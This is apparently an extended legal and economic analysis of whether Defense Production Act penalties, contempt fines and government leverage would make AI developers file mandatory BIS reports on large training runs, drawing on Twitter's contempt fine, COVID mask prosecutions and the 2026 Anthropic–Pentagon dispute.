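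Suppose a court orders a developer to file one missing report by 1 June and sets a fine of $100,000 for each day it is late. After two days the developer owes $200,000, which is the likely criminal maximum for one missed report. After 30 days it owes $3 million, fifteen times that maximum. If the judge thought a fixed daily fine was too small, the judge could make it increase over time. The table shows the totals under several schedules.

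| Schedule | After 3 days | After 10 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal maximum, one missed report | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $100,000 a day | $300,000 | $1 million | $3 million |
| $100,000 a day, doubling each week | $300,000 | $1.3 million | $13.7 million |
| $50,000 a day, doubling each day | $350,000 | $51.2 million | $53.7 trillion |

No company could pay the last of these totals, but a federal judge did impose that schedule on Twitter in 2023.

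### Twitter's $350,000 fine

The D.C. Circuit's *In re Sealed Case* (2023) arose from Special Counsel Jack Smith's investigation of interference with the transfer of power after the 2020 presidential election. On 17 January 2023, Smith's office obtained a search warrant requiring Twitter to hand over data from Donald Trump's account by 27 January, and a separate order forbidding the company to tell anyone about the warrant. Twitter objected to the secrecy order but not to the warrant, and on 1 February it told the government that it would not hand over the data until a court had ruled on that objection.

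At a hearing on 7 February the judge found Twitter in contempt but gave it until 5 p.m. that day to comply without a fine. Its lawyer said she believed the company could meet the deadline. The judge asked the government what the fine should be if Twitter did not, and adopted its proposal of $50,000 a day, doubling daily. She noted that Twitter had sold for more than $40 billion and that its owner was worth more than $180 billion.

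Twitter produced some of the records on time and the last of them at 8:06 p.m. on 9 February, 51 hours late. The judge counted the delay as three days and fined the company $350,000. Twitter argued that it had acted in good faith and substantially complied, but the trial judge and the appeals court rejected this. Neither court would let it postpone payment during the appeal.

The appeals court called the schedule of fines "highly coercive", according to Law & Crime, and agreed with Twitter that after about a month the fine would have exceeded the annual output of the world economy. It upheld the fine partly because Twitter had seemed to accept the formula and partly because $350,000 was reasonable for a company of that size. A developer that objected at the hearing might well get a gentler schedule. Still, Twitter had held out for more than a week before the fines began, and it produced everything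 about two days after they did.

Twitter was disobeying a judge from the day it missed the deadline, because a search warrant is already a court order. In a DPA case, a developer that ignored a BIS survey would be disobeying only BIS until the government went to court and won.

### Detection, delay and late compliance

The government can issue a subpoena on suspicion alone, but it needs evidence of a violation to get a court order under section 706. In either case, BIS has to know which company to pursue, and it might never learn of a developer that trained a model in secret on an unreported cluster.

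BIS would also depend on the Attorney General, who controls DPA litigation and could decline to enforce a subpoena or settle the case on easy terms.

Enforcing a subpoena in court can take more than a year. In *Westside Ford*, 16 months passed between the subpoena and the appeals court's ruling, and in *Wockner*, 21 months did. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Judge issues order of civil contempt against United Associates Lighting Corp* (2015), the department asked a court in October 2014 to enforce a subpoena for retirement-plan documents, and the judge imposed a daily contempt fine in December 2015. Appeals account for part of the delay in the two Seattle cases, and a company must normally obey an order while it appeals unless a court suspends it. But the training run in the earlier example lasted only from September to late January. If BIS first learned of it in November, served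 a subpoena that month and went to court in December, the developer could easily finish training before a judge ruled, though the report might still arrive before the model's release.

A company that eventually complies may pay very little, because coercive fines start only when it misses the court's deadline and a judge may cancel them once it complies. Lawfare (2026) reported that in February 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota ordered a government lawyer to pay $500 a day for contempt in an immigration case. The contempt ended without the lawyer paying anything.

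A technology company fared almost as well in a case described in Morrison Foerster's *Partial Compliance Is Not Compliance* (2026). In August 2025, the government served it with a search warrant for data from a user's account. The user deleted the account three days after the warrant was issued, before the company had preserved it. The company's standard search tools could not reach the queue where deleted data stayed for about 30 days. It produced some records after the government pressed it, and more after a magistrate judge found initial grounds for contempt. The case ended in June 2026, when the company admitted that its tools were inadequate and paid the government's costs and fees.

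An AI developer could ignore a survey, ignore the subpoena, argue in court for months, and then hand over the information on the last day the judge allowed, without owing any contempt fine. The government could then punish the delay only by criminal prosecution, which it could still pursue because filing late does not undo a willful failure to meet the original deadline.

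## How often the penalties have been used

Federal prosecutors have used the DPA's criminal penalties in recent years, but the known cases involve hoarding medical supplies, not withholding information. Web searches turn up no prosecution of a company for refusing a BIS survey, no lawsuit to enforce a BIS survey subpoena, and no sign that BIS ever referred such a company to the Justice Department. This is only weak evidence that none of these things happened, because web searches can miss court filings and a company that complies once subpoenaed leaves no court record.

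The two Seattle car dealers' cases show that the government went to court over DPA demands for information during the Korean War. But those demands came from a price-control agency and were unrelated to industrial surveys.

### How BIS runs its surveys

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It usually does so at the request of another agency, such as the Defense Department or NASA. BIS explains in *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base* that many of these agencies have no legal power to make companies answer.

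A survey can go to a handful of companies or to thousands. In November 2026, Newsroom America published an announcement that BIS and the Department of War (the current name for the Defense Department) would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, and what limits its use in defense production.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tests a draft on experts and companies before it sends a survey. For a 2022 survey of the chip industry, it consulted staff at Intel, Micron and Samsung, among others, according to its *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*. BIS then sends a letter to each company on its list. In its *Air Force Distribution Letter*, it told companies in the Air Force's supply chain that federal law required an answer within 30 days. It added that it had worked with many industries before and expected similar cooperation. On the chip survey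 form, BIS warned more bluntly that failure to respond could lead to a $10,000 fine or imprisonment.

In practice the deadline is flexible. BIS tells companies that it is normal to receive feedback, required changes and an extension after a first attempt. It encourages them to send a partial answer as the deadline approaches, so there is a record of their response. A survey counts as complete only when BIS certifies it. BIS sent out the chip survey on 21 October 2022 and finished collecting answers in May 2023.

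BIS's budget for the chip survey also suggests that it prefers persuasion. It set aside $796,800 of a total of about $1.26 million for "compliance support", more than twice the cost of the three employees assigned to the project. The money probably paid for people to help companies with the form and to chase late replies.

If a company still does not answer properly, BIS can return the response with a new due date before resorting to a subpoena. When BIS published its survey regulation in the Federal Register in 2015, it mentioned no past case in which it had needed to subpoena a company. One public commenter said the government had used the DPA in 2011 to seize equipment from telecommunications companies. BIS replied that it does not seize property under the DPA in connection with criminal charges.

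No warning letter to a company that ignored a survey has become public. A separate Commerce Department rule, which covers priority orders under Title I, describes how such a letter could work. If a company breaks that rule by accident, the department may tell it in writing what went wrong and how to correct it, and may then treat a failure to correct the problem as a willful violation. The rule does not govern surveys, but a written reminder from BIS would have much the same effect, because a company that ignored the reminder would have difficulty claiming it had forgotten the survey.

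### How many companies answer

The best figures come from the chip survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent it to about 200 organizations and received responses from 194, according to its *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023). The respondents accounted for an estimated 95% of the revenue of American companies that design or make chips, so the largest companies evidently answered. BIS may have exempted some of the few missing organizations, and others may have closed or merged, so they did not necessarily refuse.

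The results of a much larger survey are harder to interpret. In July 2015, BIS began surveying facilities that hold security clearances for defense work. By May 2017 it had sent out 10,000 surveys and had 6,884 respondents, according to a presentation by two BIS analysts, Boylan and Phillips (2017). That 69% is not a final response rate, because BIS was sending the surveys in waves of about 1,000 and was still collecting answers. The 3,116 missing replies, equal to about three waves, could have been not yet due, late or refused.

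The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has to estimate the burden its surveys place on industry each year. In one estimate, it assumed that companies would return 75% of 28,000 forms, which would leave 7,000 unanswered. The 75% is a planning assumption rather than a measured rate. In the same document, BIS calculated the total hours as if all 28,000 companies would reply, and it used the same totals in 2025 when it renewed its permission to run surveys. It may actually send far fewer forms. Still, BIS presumably does not expect prosecutors to charge every company that fails to reply, since it assumed that a quarter of these mandatory surveys would go unanswered.

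Outside reviewers have not identified refusals as a major problem either. Russell (2025), in *Defense Production Act*, presented to Congress the findings of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, on federal use of the DPA from 2018 to 2024. The Title VII difficulties he described were the slow process for setting up voluntary agreements with industry and the sharing of lessons between agencies. He did not mention companies refusing to answer surveys, but the review was about how agencies used their powers, so it might have missed a small number of refusals.

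### Prosecutions for hoarding medical supplies

The recent DPA prosecutions relied on a different part of the law. Title I forbids people to stockpile materials that the President has designated as scarce, either beyond what they reasonably need or to resell above the prevailing market price. President Trump invoked the DPA on 18 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the government designated N95 respirator masks as scarce that month. Attorney General William Barr also created a national task force on hoarding and price gouging (Codinha, 2020, *COVID-19 fraud and price gouging results in charges under Defense Production Act*).

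The stated maximum penalty for willful hoarding is the same as in section 705.

Prosecutors filed the first DPA charges of the pandemic in April 2020 against Amardeep Singh, a Long Island store owner. They alleged markups of as much as 1,328% on disposable masks, according to Shearman & Sterling's *U.S. Attorney’s Office Charges New York Resident With COVID-19-Related Price Gouging*. Instead of going to trial, Singh admitted selling supplies at inflated prices and made a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors pause a case while the defendant meets conditions. He had to donate protective equipment worth more than $450,000, or 45 times the stated maximum fine, according to the Department of Justice's *Long Island Man Agrees to Donate Personal Protective Equipment*.

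Later that month, the Department of Justice announced the arrest of a California lawyer and an Arizona businessman for conspiring to violate the DPA. Several other defendants pleaded guilty or agreed to:

- Imran Selcuk, who sold masks online and at his pizzeria, sometimes at a 500% markup, pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor, according to Law360's *NY Man Pleads Guilty To Face Mask Hoarding, Price-Gouging* (2021).
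- Niki Schwarz, who owned a spa in Santa Monica and had accumulated nearly 20,000 N95 masks, agreed to plead guilty to one misdemeanor, according to the Department of Justice.
- Two brothers who ran a business on Long Island pleaded guilty in 2021, more than a year into the pandemic, as the Department of Justice reported.

Some cases took much longer. In August 2023, prosecutors charged Jason Colantuoni with conspiring to overcharge hospitals for masks at the start of the pandemic, and he agreed to plead guilty, according to the Department of Justice's *Norfolk Man Charged with Price Gouging N95 Masks* (2023). In October 2024, more than four years after the pandemic began, they charged two brothers, Daniel and Jeffrey Motha. The Department of Justice reported that a judge sentenced each brother to a year of probation and a $9,500 fine, which also covered a separate crime of shipping misbranded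 masks.

These cases are only examples, but they show that prosecutors will bring DPA charges even though the crime is a misdemeanor.

### A fine of $314,165

The most important case for section 705 involved Milk & Honey Ventures, a Brooklyn company. In March 2020, it and two partners bought 250,000 KN95 masks, which are similar to N95s. It and one of the partners then sold 100,000 of them to a New Jersey grocery chain for $5.25 each, a markup of more than 400%.

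The company pleaded guilty. The Department of Justice's *Brooklyn Company Admits Price Gouging KN95 Masks During COVID-19 Pandemic* gave the maximum fine as $200,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever was greatest, rather than the $10,000 in the DPA. The court sentenced the company to a year of probation and a fine of $314,165, according to the Department of Justice.

This is good evidence that the general sentencing law, 18 U.S.C. 3571, also raises the maximum fine under section 705, because the two penalty clauses are alike in every respect that matters to that law. The evidence is not conclusive, because the company pleaded guilty and had little reason to dispute the maximum. A developer that went to trial could still argue that the maximum is $10,000.

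Because the fine exceeded $200,000, it apparently rested on the gain-or-loss rule. The masks sold for $5.25 each, a markup of more than 400%, so each had cost less than $1.05 and the gross gain on 100,000 masks was more than $420,000. Twice that gain is more than $840,000, well above the fine the court imposed.

The same calculation would rarely help prosecutors in a reporting case, because a developer's revenue from an unreported model does not come directly from the failure to report it. The profit on the masks came directly from the crime, which was selling them at an inflated price.

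### Why these cases say little about reports

A hoarding case is much easier to justify to a jury, or to a prosecutor with limited time, than a case against a company that did not answer a BIS survey. In the hoarding cases, hospitals and grocery stores overpaid for masks during an emergency, and the defendants profited. The direct result of an unanswered survey is a gap in a government study.

Most of the known defendants were individuals or small businesses, and none had the money or legal staff of a leading AI developer. A developer could contest the meaning of "willfully", how it had to count operations, and the government's authority to require the reports. The mask sellers had fewer arguments, and several settled or pleaded guilty.

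The government also has less need for a criminal case when it wants a report. A prosecution could punish someone who had already sold masks at inflated prices, but when a company fails to answer a survey, BIS usually still wants the information. It can send reminders, extend the deadline or serve a subpoena, all of which are more likely than a criminal trial to get an answer quickly. There might therefore be very few prosecutions even if BIS enforced its surveys strictly.

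The wave of mask cases also depended on unusual political attention. The President had invoked the DPA, the Attorney General had set up a task force, and federal prosecutors were looking for cases. A President could make AI reporting a similar priority, but there is no record of this happening for any BIS survey.

### Compliance with the January 2024 AI survey

At least some AI companies answered the survey that BIS issued on 26 January 2024. In its proposed rule that September, BIS explained what companies that had "already submitted complete information" would have to do next. In October, the Department of Commerce said that developers of the most powerful systems had notified it of their safety test results and training plans.

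Neither document gives the number of companies that BIS surveyed or the number that answered. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, but this does not establish either number, because the estimate is for September 2024 and the survey went out eight months earlier and included companies that were only planning to develop such models. The Commerce Department's statement also does not specify whether every company answered every question.

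Companies' survey answers are confidential. BIS normally publishes only combined figures, which would be difficult here because totals from so few companies might reveal what one of them reported. But the confidentiality rule probably would not prevent BIS from disclosing how many surveys it sent and how many came back, as it did for the chip industry.

A small survey is easier to enforce informally because BIS can call each company. Boylan and Phillips reported that all ten companies took part in a pilot survey of biomedical companies' cybersecurity. The AI survey probably benefited from the same close attention, but it asked for more sensitive information. Akin noted that the responses were meant to inform the government about some of AI companies' most sensitive projects.

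BIS also had little time to take a company to court. Less than a year passed between the AI survey and the revocation of Executive Order 14110, and the chip survey took seven months to collect. The lack of known enforcement action over the AI survey therefore does not show that every company complied.

### What the lack of prosecutions can show

If BIS surveys 100 companies and prosecutors charge none of them, all 100 may have answered fully. But 80 may have answered while BIS gave up on the other 20, or all 100 may have returned the form while 20 left out projects that BIS did not know about. A published response rate would show the missing answers in the second case, but finding the omitted projects in the third would take an inspection or an informant.

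The response rate to the chip survey suggests that most companies at least returned a form, but they may have done so for reasons other than fear of the penalty. Chip companies told BIS that government incentives were essential to building factories in the United States, so they had reason to want officials to understand their business, even though BIS said that individual answers would not affect their eligibility for funding. Companies that depend on defense contracts also have reason to stay on good terms with the government. An AI developer that sells mainly to the public might have less to gain from answering.

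There is also some evidence that BIS tolerates noncompliance. It extends deadlines, accepts partial answers for a time, and assumes in its cost estimate that a quarter of companies will not reply. This may be sensible, since BIS needs good data more than convictions. But a company that knows this could reasonably expect several reminders before facing any legal risk.

BIS has a list of everyone who received a survey, so a company cannot easily hide that it never answered. It could more easily hide a false or incomplete answer. Under the quarterly rule that BIS proposed for AI, BIS would have had no such list, so a developer that concealed a large training run and reported nothing could have looked the same as one that had nothing to report.

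## Would the penalties change a large AI company's decision?

The maximum fines could deter a company that only wants to avoid paperwork, if it thinks prosecution is reasonably likely, but they are far too small to deter one protecting a valuable secret. Much of the pressure to report would come from legal bills, executives' fear of a criminal record and the company's need for government contracts.

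### A simple model of deterrence

Economists usually analyze this kind of decision with a model from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker treated breaking the law as an ordinary choice that people make when they expect to gain more than they lose. He argued that a useful theory of crime needs no special account of offenders' psychology or inherited traits.

In this model, a company gains by withholding a report if

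B > pS + R

B is the benefit of withholding the report, p is the chance of punishment, S is the size of the punishment in dollars, and R is everything else the company expects to lose, such as its reputation or government business. If the fine is $1,000 and the chance of paying it is 10%, then the expected fine, pS, is $100. A company that would gain $150 by withholding the report would expect a net gain unless R were at least $50.

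In this formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment. Raising the fine is usually cheaper for a government, because catching more offenders takes more investigators and prosecutors.

A company would be punished only if the government discovered the missing report, decided to prosecute and won the case. If the chances of these steps were, for illustration, 50%, 20% and 70%, the overall chance of punishment would be 7%. The true chance may be much lower, since there is no known prosecution of a company for refusing a BIS survey.

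### The fine and the cost of paperwork

BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, divided among 15 companies, is about 333 hours each. Senior engineers and lawyers would probably answer the questions about a model's security and dangerous abilities, so $200 an hour is a more realistic assumption than the $30 used earlier. At that rate, each company would spend about $67,000 a year.

If a company has no other reason to withhold its reports, that $67,000 is the whole benefit of withholding them. A $10,000 fine would not outweigh it even if punishment were certain. The likely maximum for a company under the general sentencing law is a single fine of $200,000, and the expected fine would equal the benefit if the chance of punishment were about one in three.

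A company that ignored the proposed rule for a year would miss four quarterly notices, so it could face four counts and a maximum fine of $800,000. A chance of punishment of about 8% would then be enough to cancel out the savings. The table gives this break-even chance for several benefits, assuming that the company has no other losses, that a jury convicts on every count or none, and that the judge imposes the maximum fine.

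| Benefit of not reporting for a year | One $10,000 fine | One $200,000 fine | Four $200,000 fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67,000 (333 hours at $200) | Never deters | 33% | 8% |
| $200,000 (1,000 hours at $200) | Never deters | 100% | 25% |
| $5 million (value of secrecy) | Never deters | Never deters | Never deters |

The second row shows what would happen if only five companies shared the 5,000 hours. All the benefits are assumptions, including the $5 million.

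With the illustrative 7% chance of punishment, the expected fine for four missed notices would be $56,000, slightly less than the $67,000 saved. A 9% chance would raise it to $72,000, slightly more than the savings, but no company could estimate its chance of prosecution that precisely. If the company thought the chance was only 1%, the expected fine would be $8,000, and the fine alone would give it little reason to report.

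### Revenue and training costs

The fines are tiny compared with a leading developer's finances. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as a $380 billion company. Four maximum fines would be about 0.0002% of that, like a fine of about $2 for a household worth $1 million.

The journalist Barbara Booth reported in 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was generating billions of dollars in annualized revenue. A product earning $2 billion a year would bring in $800,000 in about three and a half hours.

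The reporting threshold also gives a rough idea of training costs. If each AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. The earlier example's run, which used 2 × 10^26 operations between September and late January, would cost about $280 million, or $1.9 million a day. Four maximum fines would equal the cost of about ten hours of that run. The estimate leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so the full cost of developing the model would be higher.

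In Becker's model, a company weighs the fine against the benefit of breaking the law, so its wealth alone does not make the fine ineffective. A rich company has no more reason than a poor one to risk $800,000 to save $67,000. Size matters more than wealth because a large company may have much more to gain from keeping a training run secret.

### The value of secrecy

The proposed rule would have required a developer to disclose its training plans, its security measures and any failed safety tests. A competitor or a thief would learn a lot from this information.

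The DPA's confidentiality rule reduces the risk of a leak, but officials can still make mistakes and hackers can break into government computers. In the Federal Register, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. Suppose a leak would cost a developer $100 million and reporting creates a 1% chance of one. The expected loss from reporting is then $1 million, more than the maximum fine for four missed notices, even if punishment is certain.

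A developer might also worry about how the government itself would use the report. BIS justified the rule by the defense industry's need for capable models, so a company that did not want to sell its model for military use might see the report as a first step toward an order to supply the model.

When a crime produces a large gain, the law can scale the penalty by allowing a fine of twice that gain. Even then, the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the chance of punishment is above 50%. With a 7% chance and a $5 million gain, the expected fine would be $700,000.

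### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can even make compliance worse. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), the economists Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay after closing time. For the first four weeks, according to their 1998 draft, the researchers only counted late parents. Six of the centers then charged 10 shekels, less than $3 at the time, for each child whose parent was more than ten minutes late. The other four centers served as a comparison and charged no fine.

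Lateness at the six centers rose after the fine began and settled at about twice its earlier level. It stayed high after the centers dropped the fine 12 weeks later. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

An AI company might reason in the same way. If executives believe the worst result of not reporting is a $10,000 fine, they may stop asking whether they have a duty to report and consider only whether staying silent is worth $10,000. This is a good argument against advertising a very low maximum fine.

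But the comparison has limits. A French city also fined parents for collecting their children late, and after a year it had not had the same problem. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, the city explained the trouble lateness caused staff, and it could ultimately exclude the child. The DPA also has consequences beyond the fine. A company that pays a criminal fine has a conviction, must still file the report, and may face a court order with contempt fines that grow each day.

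### Why most companies would probably report

Even an unsuccessful prosecution would cost a company much more than reporting. If a criminal investigation would cost $2 million in legal fees, and refusing to report creates a 10% chance of one, the expected legal bill is $200,000, three times the assumed cost of a year's reporting. On these assumptions, a company that only wants to save money should file its reports even if prosecutors never win a case.

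Government business gives the company a larger reason to cooperate. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If a tenth of a contract that size is profit, and refusing to report creates even a 1 in 300 chance of losing it, the expected loss is about $67,000, equal to the assumed savings on paperwork.

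A company can also lose its standing as a trusted supplier. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get the security clearance it needed for classified work. If a company lost its standing, an already cleared rival could take over some of its classified work long before the company could rebuild its position.

The executives who make the decision also face personal risks. A general counsel who tells staff to ignore a notice could get a criminal record and up to a year in prison. Suppose an executive would pay $5 million to avoid that outcome and puts its chance at 1%. The executive would be taking on a risk equivalent to a $50,000 personal cost to save the company $67,000, and would probably receive very little of the savings. A lawyer might also lose the right to practice. It is hard for the company to compensate executives for these risks, since it generally may not pay their criminal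 fines.

The probation sentences in the mask cases suggest that the risk of prison for failing to file a report is small, since the conduct in those cases was easier to condemn. Still, an executive at a well-known company may fear the conviction more than the sentence.

The high response rate to BIS's chip survey suggests that companies often answer even when the expected fine is close to zero. If they had weighed only the fine against the work of responding, many would have ignored the survey. However, an AI developer might be less cooperative than chip companies that wanted government support.

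Experience with fines on large companies is also mixed. Twitter resisted a search warrant until its contempt fines began, which suggests that a rich company will respond to a fine that is certain and growing. The criminal fine in section 705 is neither certain nor growing. The Hecht department store improved its compliance before any court ordered it to, but it had broken the rules by mistake and had no strong reason to resist them.

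Most of these pressures depend on the government finding out about a violation. A company that openly refuses to answer a survey risks its contracts immediately, but one that hides a training run risks them only if someone discovers it. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected loss on a $200 million contract is at most $2 million. That is ample reason not to hide a run just to avoid paperwork, but it does not outweigh the benefit of keeping a secret worth $5 million.

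### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much pressure the government can put on an AI company and how a company may respond. The dispute was over supplying AI models to the military, not training-run reports.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, which prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

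On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would stop other agencies and military contractors from working with it and designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions.

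The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Hegseth was probably threatening to use the supply powers in Title I, not the information-gathering power in Title VII that Executive Order 14110 relied on.

It was unclear whether Title I allowed the government to demand Claude without the restrictions. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product and that the DPA does not clearly let the government make a company create one. An order to retrain the model would have been harder to defend than an order to change the contract.

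Rozenshtein expected that a company facing a formal DPA order would probably comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to block the order. If this prediction is right, even a modest criminal penalty can be enough to make a company obey an order while challenging it. Rozenshtein added that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. The stated maximum penalty for disobeying a Title I order is the same as in section 705.

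On 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to drop the two restrictions, writing in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that "these threats do not change our position". He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

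The government then used its power as a customer instead of the DPA. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

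### What the refusal cost

Anthropic sued on 9 March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes a court filing by the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, who estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue were at risk from Defense Department work alone. He wrote that the government's actions could reduce revenue across the whole business that year by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $2 billion would be 2,500 times the maximum fine for four missed notices.

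Anthropic had reason to emphasize its potential losses when asking a court for help, and it gave its customers a calmer account. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the formal designation was narrow and did not affect the vast majority of customers. Both accounts can be true, because Rao's estimate allowed for customers interpreting the ban more broadly than the law required. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

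The dispute also brought Anthropic some benefits. Booth reported that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store on 28 February, the day after the break with the government. Federal agencies also remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April, the company held talks with the White House about its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. In the deterrence model, R is therefore hard to predict, because a refusal may attract some customers while driving others away.

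Courts have disagreed about whether the government could impose these losses. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the department could choose another AI supplier but could not impose such broad penalties on the company for its views.

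Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a separate supply chain law, which the company challenged in the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, calling the company's risk of financial harm "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Samuel Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing, but the case was still open in November.

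### How far the dispute applies to reporting

Anthropic risked no DPA penalty by refusing, because Hegseth threatened to use the law but did not issue an order under it. Its refusal therefore does not show that it would ignore a DPA order. By contrast, the company would have been legally required to answer a BIS survey as soon as it received one.

The company also had an unusually strong objection. It told the court that removing the restrictions would erode its founding purpose. Amodei's statement said it had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue on principle, to stop companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. Few developers are likely to feel as strongly about a confidential report. Rozenshtein noted that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, which suggests that much weaker pressure is enough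 to get a company to agree when it has no deep objection.

The losses Anthropic faced came from a President and a defense secretary who wanted to make an issue of its refusal, so a missed report would not automatically lead to similar losses. An administration that disliked AI reporting might do nothing about a missed report, and Rozenshtein recalled that Republicans had called the Biden reporting requirement "overreach". Even a determined administration might hesitate to cut off a developer whose models its agencies needed.

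Judge Lin's ruling suggests that if a company publicly criticized the reporting rule and then lost unrelated contracts, it could argue that the government was punishing the criticism. A company that quietly ignored a survey could hardly make a free-speech claim. The government would face less legal risk if it used the DPA's own remedies, but these threaten a large developer with far smaller losses than the Pentagon's measures did.

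## How the duty and its penalties can lapse or be struck down

Prosecutors can punish a company for withholding a report only if the company had a valid legal duty to file it. A larger fine would not change that. The AI reporting duty could fail if a President revoked it, the DPA expired, BIS neglected a paperwork rule, or a court decided that the DPA did not authorize it.

### A duty that depends on the President

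Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months before President Trump signed its revocation. If BIS had finalized its quarterly reporting rule by then, the rule would have outlasted the order, because an agency normally has to issue a new rule to withdraw an old one. But the new administration could have stopped enforcing it the same day.

There is no sign that Congress or the President has replaced the duty with a new requirement that developers report training runs to the federal government. The review that Trump set up in June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, is voluntary, so prosecutors cannot charge a developer under section 705 for declining it.

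BIS could still create a duty for particular companies by sending them a survey. The DPA would have to be in force, but BIS would not need a new executive order.

### The sunset date

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), and has let the law lapse at least twice in the past 40 years. The first lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War. The second began after 30 September 2025, when a six-year extension ran out during a government shutdown, and lasted about six weeks.

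Since then Congress has renewed the DPA for a few months at a time.

| Law | Date of law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for 2019 | August 2018 | 30 September 2025 |
| Stopgap funding law (P.L. 119-37) | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law (H.R. 6500) | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

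The latest extension moved the date in the DPA's sunset clause from 30 September to 11 December 2026. It is easy to miss because it is a single sentence in section 2004 of H.R. 6500, which the Congressional Record printed on 1 September, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) mentioned transportation and veterans' programs but not the DPA. Smith's *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (2026) reported that the bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48.

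As of 5 December 2026, section 705 is in force, but it and government funding both expire in six days. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, reported on 3 December that Senate leaders were preparing to combine another stopgap with the annual defense bill. Congress attached each of the last three DPA extensions to one of these two kinds of bill, so it could easily attach a fourth to the combined package. But a dispute over something unrelated, such as military operations against Iran, could delay the package and let the DPA lapse again.

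### "Two years thereafter"

The DPA's text leaves some doubt about whether section 705 still applies after the sunset date. The sunset clause, section 717(a), ends all of Title VII except sections 707, 708 and 721. Section 705 is in Title VII and is not one of the exceptions. Yet section 705(a) gives the President the power to obtain information while the DPA is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter".

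A company could argue that the two-year period ends when section 705, which contains it, expires, because Congress exempted other parts of Title VII from the sunset but not this one. The government could reply that this reading gives the words "two years thereafter" no effect, since the period would always end at the moment it was supposed to begin. It could add that Congress had no reason to list section 705 among the permanent exceptions when it had already given the section a temporary one.

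The government has the better argument here, because courts try to give every phrase in a law some effect. No court appears to have settled the question. Even if the power to request information survives for two years, it probably narrows. The President may obtain only information that is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the DPA. Once the powers to prioritize contracts and finance production have ended, the remaining work is mostly winding up old contracts, investigating earlier violations and running the few permanent sections. A new survey of AI developers would fit that work poorly, though the government could point out that Congress expressly included industry studies in section 705(a).

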